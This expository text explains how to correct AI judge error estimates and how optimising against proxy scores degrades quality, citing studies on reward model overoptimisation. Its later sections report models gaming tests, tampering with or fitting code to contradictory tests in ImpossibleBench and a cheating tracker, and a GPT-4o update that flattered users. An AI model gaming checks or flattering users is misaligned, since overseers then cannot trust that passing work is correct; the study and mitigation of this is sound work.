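LARA's labels are no longer a random sample, so the average difference between human and model on them is a poor estimate of the difference on the rest. The firm can still estimate an average from selected items if it gives each item a known chance of selection and weights its label by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of summaries of short tickets and 45% of summaries of long ones, and a fifth of the tickets are long. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a rule that makes the chance of selection proportional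 to the square root of the error rate, so a long ticket is three times as likely to get a label. With 100 labels for 3,000 tickets, about 57 go to short tickets and 43 to long ones. Each short-ticket label then counts for 42 tickets and each long-ticket label for 14. This takes about a quarter fewer labels than random selection for the same precision.

The firm doesn't know the 5% and the 45% in advance, so it has to estimate them from early labels or from the judge's stated confidence, which may be unreliable. Every item also needs some chance of being selected for human labeling. If people never look at items on which the judge reports high confidence, they won't find the mistakes it makes there.

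An agent can also choose which examples people review, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro and the SQL review by Jin and colleagues, where experts confirmed 83% of the agent's flags on one benchmark. This makes good use of experts' time, but the flags alone don't give an error rate. Suppose an agent flags 300 of 1,000 examples and experts confirm 250 errors. If the experts also read 100 random examples from the 700 without a flag and find 10 errors, those 700 probably contain about 70 errors, for a total of about 320. Without the second sample, the reported total would be 250. The workflow that Jin and colleagues propose for new benchmarks has this weakness because no one reviews the annotations the agent approves.

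### An average and a single output

Correction works for an average, though not for a single summary, because errors in both directions can offset each other and a sample is enough to measure the net error. The firm now knows that about 71% of its 3,000 summaries are accurate. From the reader's table, it can also estimate that 9 in 76 of the judge's passes are wrong, or about 270 of the 2,310 summaries that passed, but it can't tell which ones. More labels would make the estimate more precise, but a summary that passed and that nobody has read would still have about a 12% chance of being wrong.

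Dividing the summaries into groups gives somewhat more specific error rates. A pass may be wrong 4% of the time for short tickets and 30% of the time for long ones. These rates still describe groups rather than individual summaries, and the firm has to decide whether they are low enough for its intended use.

Whether a person should check a summary that passed the automatic check depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose 12% of passed summaries are wrong, and a reader charges $10 to check one and would catch any error. Checking is then worthwhile when an undetected error would cost more than about $85, since 12% of that is roughly $10. A wrong summary in a quarterly count of complaints probably costs less, and the manager needs only the corrected average. But if the manager is about to refund a large customer because of one summary, someone should read the ticket first.

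## What happens when a system is optimised against a proxy

A judge's error rate applies only to outputs similar to those it was measured on. About 12% of the summaries that the firm's judge passed were wrong, but that figure stops holding when the firm uses the judge to choose outputs, for instance by having the model write 100 memos and sending the manager the one with the highest score, or when it trains the model to score well.

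Suppose one memo in 1,000 has a fault that the judge scores as a strength, such as a confident explanation with no evidence behind it, and the judge gives only those memos full marks. A reader who checks 100 random memos has a 90% chance of seeing none of them, so the judge will look reliable. But if the firm always sends the top-scoring memo, it will send a faulty one about 10% of the time when choosing from 100 memos and about 63% of the time when choosing from 1,000.

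### Why the top score overstates quality

Even random errors inflate the winning score. Suppose memo quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The scores then correlate with quality at about 0.7, as they did for the firm's judge. On average, the best-scoring of 100 memos will score about 3.5 points above the mean, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above.

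Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = x] = x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

In the example, the fraction is one half. The firm still gets a better memo, though the improvement is smaller than the score indicates, and choosing from more memos continues to help.

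Quality can fall as the score rises only if the judge's errors get worse on unusual outputs. Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen with length. If the longer answer was always the better one in a reward model's training comparisons, the model will score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any that people compared, and at those lengths adding more no longer helps.

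### Retrying until a test passes

A program that passes its tests is only as trustworthy as the tests, and trying again doesn't change that. With the notation used earlier for the value of a pass, each attempt at a task passes with probability $q = ps + (1-p)f$. If a model may try up to $K$ times and stops at the first pass,

$$P(\text{delivers a right output}) = \frac{ps}{q}\left[1 - (1-q)^K\right].$$

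The term in brackets is the chance that the model delivers anything. The fraction in front is the chance that what it delivers is right, and $K$ doesn't appear in it.

The earlier check passes 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose 5% of attempts at a task are right, and the model retries until an output passes. After one attempt, it has delivered a right output 5% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. These figures rise to 26% and 52% after ten attempts, and to 33% and 67% with unlimited attempts. One in three delivered outputs is right however many attempts the model gets, and only a lower false-accept rate or a better model could improve that.

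When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, retrying makes the delivered outputs less reliable, because the model finishes the easy tasks early and most later passes come from hard ones. Suppose the model gets 90% of attempts right on 80 easy tasks and 1% right on 20 hard ones. The check passes every right output and 10% of wrong ones. The last two columns count each right output as 1 and subtract a penalty for each wrong one.

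| Attempts allowed | Right outputs | Wrong outputs that passed | Net value if a wrong output costs 1 | Net value if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2 | 2.8 | 69 | 61 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 4.6 | 74 | 60 |
| 10 | 80.4 | 13.3 | 67 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 81.0 | 19.0 | 62 | 5 |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had models write many solutions to the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, checked them with the benchmarks' original tests, and used much larger test suites to determine which were correct. One faulty program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

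Weaker models produced more of these false accepts. Many of them could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited retries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. Some model families degraded much more slowly than others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

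The limit disappears if $f$ is zero, as it is for a proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof. A model can then safely make thousands of attempts. This is partly why repeated attempts worked so well on the VeriContest theorems.

### Picking an output and training on the score

Picking the best of $n$ outputs does not change the model, so a fault that occurs once in a million memos will rarely appear among 100 outputs. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, so a fault that scores well can become common even if it was almost absent at first.

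Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the original model with the *KL divergence*. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives to an output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimisation,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

A KL divergence of 3 means that a typical output of the optimised system is about $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as it was before optimisation. The standard formula for the KL divergence from picking the best of $n$ outputs is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 for 100 outputs and only 10 for 60,000. The KL divergence can grow much faster in training. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

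Those experiments also show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Training produced far more of it than picking did for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither the score nor the quality.

### The curve of true quality

Measuring how quality changes as a proxy score rises requires many trustworthy judgements of the optimised outputs. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold reward.

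The gold reward rose and then fell, while the score of the small model kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for picking and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for training. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4 in training, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, then falls back to its starting value at a distance of about 12.

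The formula for picking among outputs predicted the results for up to 60,000 of them, although Gao and colleagues had chosen it using data for only up to 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the training formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting those methods for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

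Larger reward models delay the fall. In the 2022 experiments, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and warned that more capable systems might learn to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

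How much more data helps is clearer from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $K$ the largest KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $\rho$ the share of answers that suit a given prompt, then

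$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so even someone who learned the exact quality of each could do no better than pick the best of them. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, again using a large model in place of people. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many labels would raise the peak gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model almost equally well, but the data clearly ruled out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They tested picking and a mathematical approximation of training, so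 the result still needs confirming with full training runs and human labels.

Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Coste and others and by Eisenstein and others, which found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation. The second study found that some remained, as one would expect from models that share many of their mistakes. A stronger judge does not make up for criteria missing from a rubric either, as the experiment on rubric training described earlier showed.

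### Cheating on code tests

NIST notes that developers training models on coding tasks with reinforcement learning have begun to encounter *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high reward. Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a model that passes may have solved the task as intended.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed that ambiguity by altering the tests for LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one problem, the correct answer to an example was 2, but the altered test expected 3. They told the model to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. The model could therefore pass only by violating the instructions, either by tampering with the tests or by fitting its code to them.

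GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result had been changed, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9% of the simpler LiveCodeBench problems with one changed result. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment shows how finished models behave when they can pass a test only by cheating, but not how much of that behaviour their training caused.

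Current models vary enormously. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios that give agents a chance to cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
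| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Twenty-five scenarios can't cover every kind of loophole, so a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee honest work on a new task. But the best result shows that a very capable model need not cheat often, which was much less clear from the 2025 results.

### Copied mistakes, borrowed grades and flattery

For SQL, the usual training reward is execution accuracy, so a model is rewarded for repeating a mistake in the gold query. Such mistakes are common in BIRD's training data. If annotators often leave out `DISTINCT` when they count customers, a model gets a higher reward when it omits it too.

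The evidence that models learn such habits is only suggestive. SFT CodeS-15B made this mistake in the same places as the annotators, but that doesn't show that it learned the mistake from an execution reward. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on corrected queries and it scored high, but they also changed how they compared results, so the score doesn't settle the question either.

In a search reranking experiment by Clarke and Dietz, systems scored far higher with the judge whose grades they had used than with people.

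The best-known case in prose is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the new reward appears to have weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited flattery.

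OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real people, but they measured whether a user liked one reply, which is only a proxy for whether the advice was good.

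A proxy can also fail because it measures only part of the task. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained models to pick the better of two answers, which a program can mark against people's recorded choices. Models trained only on these questions came to write very short answers, because nothing rewarded full ones. The researchers fixed this by adding a small amount of ordinary reward-model training. Across seven benchmarks, the combination beat reward-model training alone by an average of 3.29 points with the larger of two reasoning models and 2.6 points with the smaller.

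### Errors that training tolerates and errors it exploits

Imperfect rewards have produced large real gains, so a list of failures alone is misleading. In the curves above, the true reward rises substantially before it falls. Training on rubrics, and even on majority votes that were often wrong, has made models considerably better. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6% of the preference labels randomly flipped, the peak reward still grew with more data in much the same way.

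Random errors do limited damage because they shrink the reward advantage of right answers without reversing it. On average, a right answer earns $s - f$ more than a wrong one, or 0.85 more for the earlier check. Training may need more examples, but it still moves towards right answers.

The overall false-accept rate can hide a kind of wrong output that always passes. Suppose a model starts with 60% right outputs, 39.9% ordinary wrong ones and 0.1% of a kind that exploits a hole in the check. Right outputs pass 95% of the time, ordinary wrong ones 10% and exploits always. The measured false-accept rate is still about 10%. In the idealised version of training that Aouad and colleagues use, each output's new probability is proportional to

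$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is its average reward and $\eta$ the strength of the optimisation.

| Strength $\eta$ | Pass rate | Right outputs | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 96% | 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 3% | 97% |

This table supports both sides of the argument about imperfect rewards. Moderate optimisation turns a mediocre model into an excellent one, even though the check is wrong fairly often. Strong optimisation ruins the model, because exploits pass the check slightly more often than right answers do. The pass rate keeps rising as optimisation increases, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

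The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the danger, as Wilson and colleagues also found when they deliberately corrupted labels. A developer needs to know whether any kind of bad output is reliably rated above good work, including kinds the model has so far rarely produced.

### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence from the original model, a common safeguard in training, worked much like stopping early. The penalty didn't give better quality at the same divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

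The theory by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For a system that picks from several outputs, this means ten times as many labels justify choosing from roughly ten times as many outputs. The rule doesn't give an exact stopping point. To find one, someone has to judge samples of the model's output during training and stop when they find it getting worse, even if the proxy score is still rising.

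### Collecting fresh labels

Developers can also collect new human comparisons of the model's current outputs and train a new reward model on those comparisons. If the firm's model has begun writing confident memos without evidence, readers will see many of these memos and can rate them lower.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their training formula. Suppose a developer divides a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

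$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ again, a single run to a distance of 8 ends with a gold reward of 1.3, below its peak. Four runs of length 2 would end with 5.8. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because later improvements should be harder to find and the formula breaks down over short distances. The comparison still explains why the timing of labels matters, since labels collected before training can't cover faults that appear only during it.

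### Hiding the checks and offering a way out

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the models read but not edit the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped the tampering, though some models still fitted their code to the tests they could see. A hidden test stops being useful if developers keep choosing models by its results, because it then becomes another target.

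Hidden tests seem less useful for detecting cheating afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to detection on programming problems, while a model judge was highly effective in clear cases. One likely reason is that an honest attempt with a bug also fails hidden tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

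Changing the instructions can sharply reduce cheating. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Honest performance dropped only slightly. A person has to answer the requests, but only on tasks where the model has found a problem.

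### Training a critic alongside the writer

A fixed check stays the same while the model learns to get past it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, the critic, to keep finding new faults:

1. The writer produces several answers to a request.
2. For each answer, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a false date or an input that would break a program.
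3. An outside validator checks that one point against a source or by running the program.
4. If the fault is real, training rewards the critic. If it isn't, training rewards the writer.

An answer is fully correct only if it passes the hardest criterion that applies to it, and the critic learns to look for that criterion. Padding an answer with true sentences should therefore raise its score less than it does under factual precision, because they don't make up for a false sentence the critic has found.

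Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B:

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used less than a fifth as many checks as the method that checks every fact. Its biographies contained slightly fewer errors, but also slightly fewer correct facts. The ordinary reward model was also an imperfect proxy that helped, but much less. In programming, RLAC had the highest average score of the methods compared while using 9% of the training data, and critics that kept learning did better than fixed ones.

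The biography result depends on FActScore, which was both the validator during training and the final measure. If FActScore wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the critic gets no reward for pointing it out, and the writer can learn to make more claims of that kind. Wu and colleagues tested on biographies of only 50 people, with no separate human check of the scores in the main comparison. The critic is also limited to faults that the validator can confirm. If it objected that the firm's memo leaves out the comparison of departure rates, a validator that only looks up the memo's stated facts would have nothing to check.
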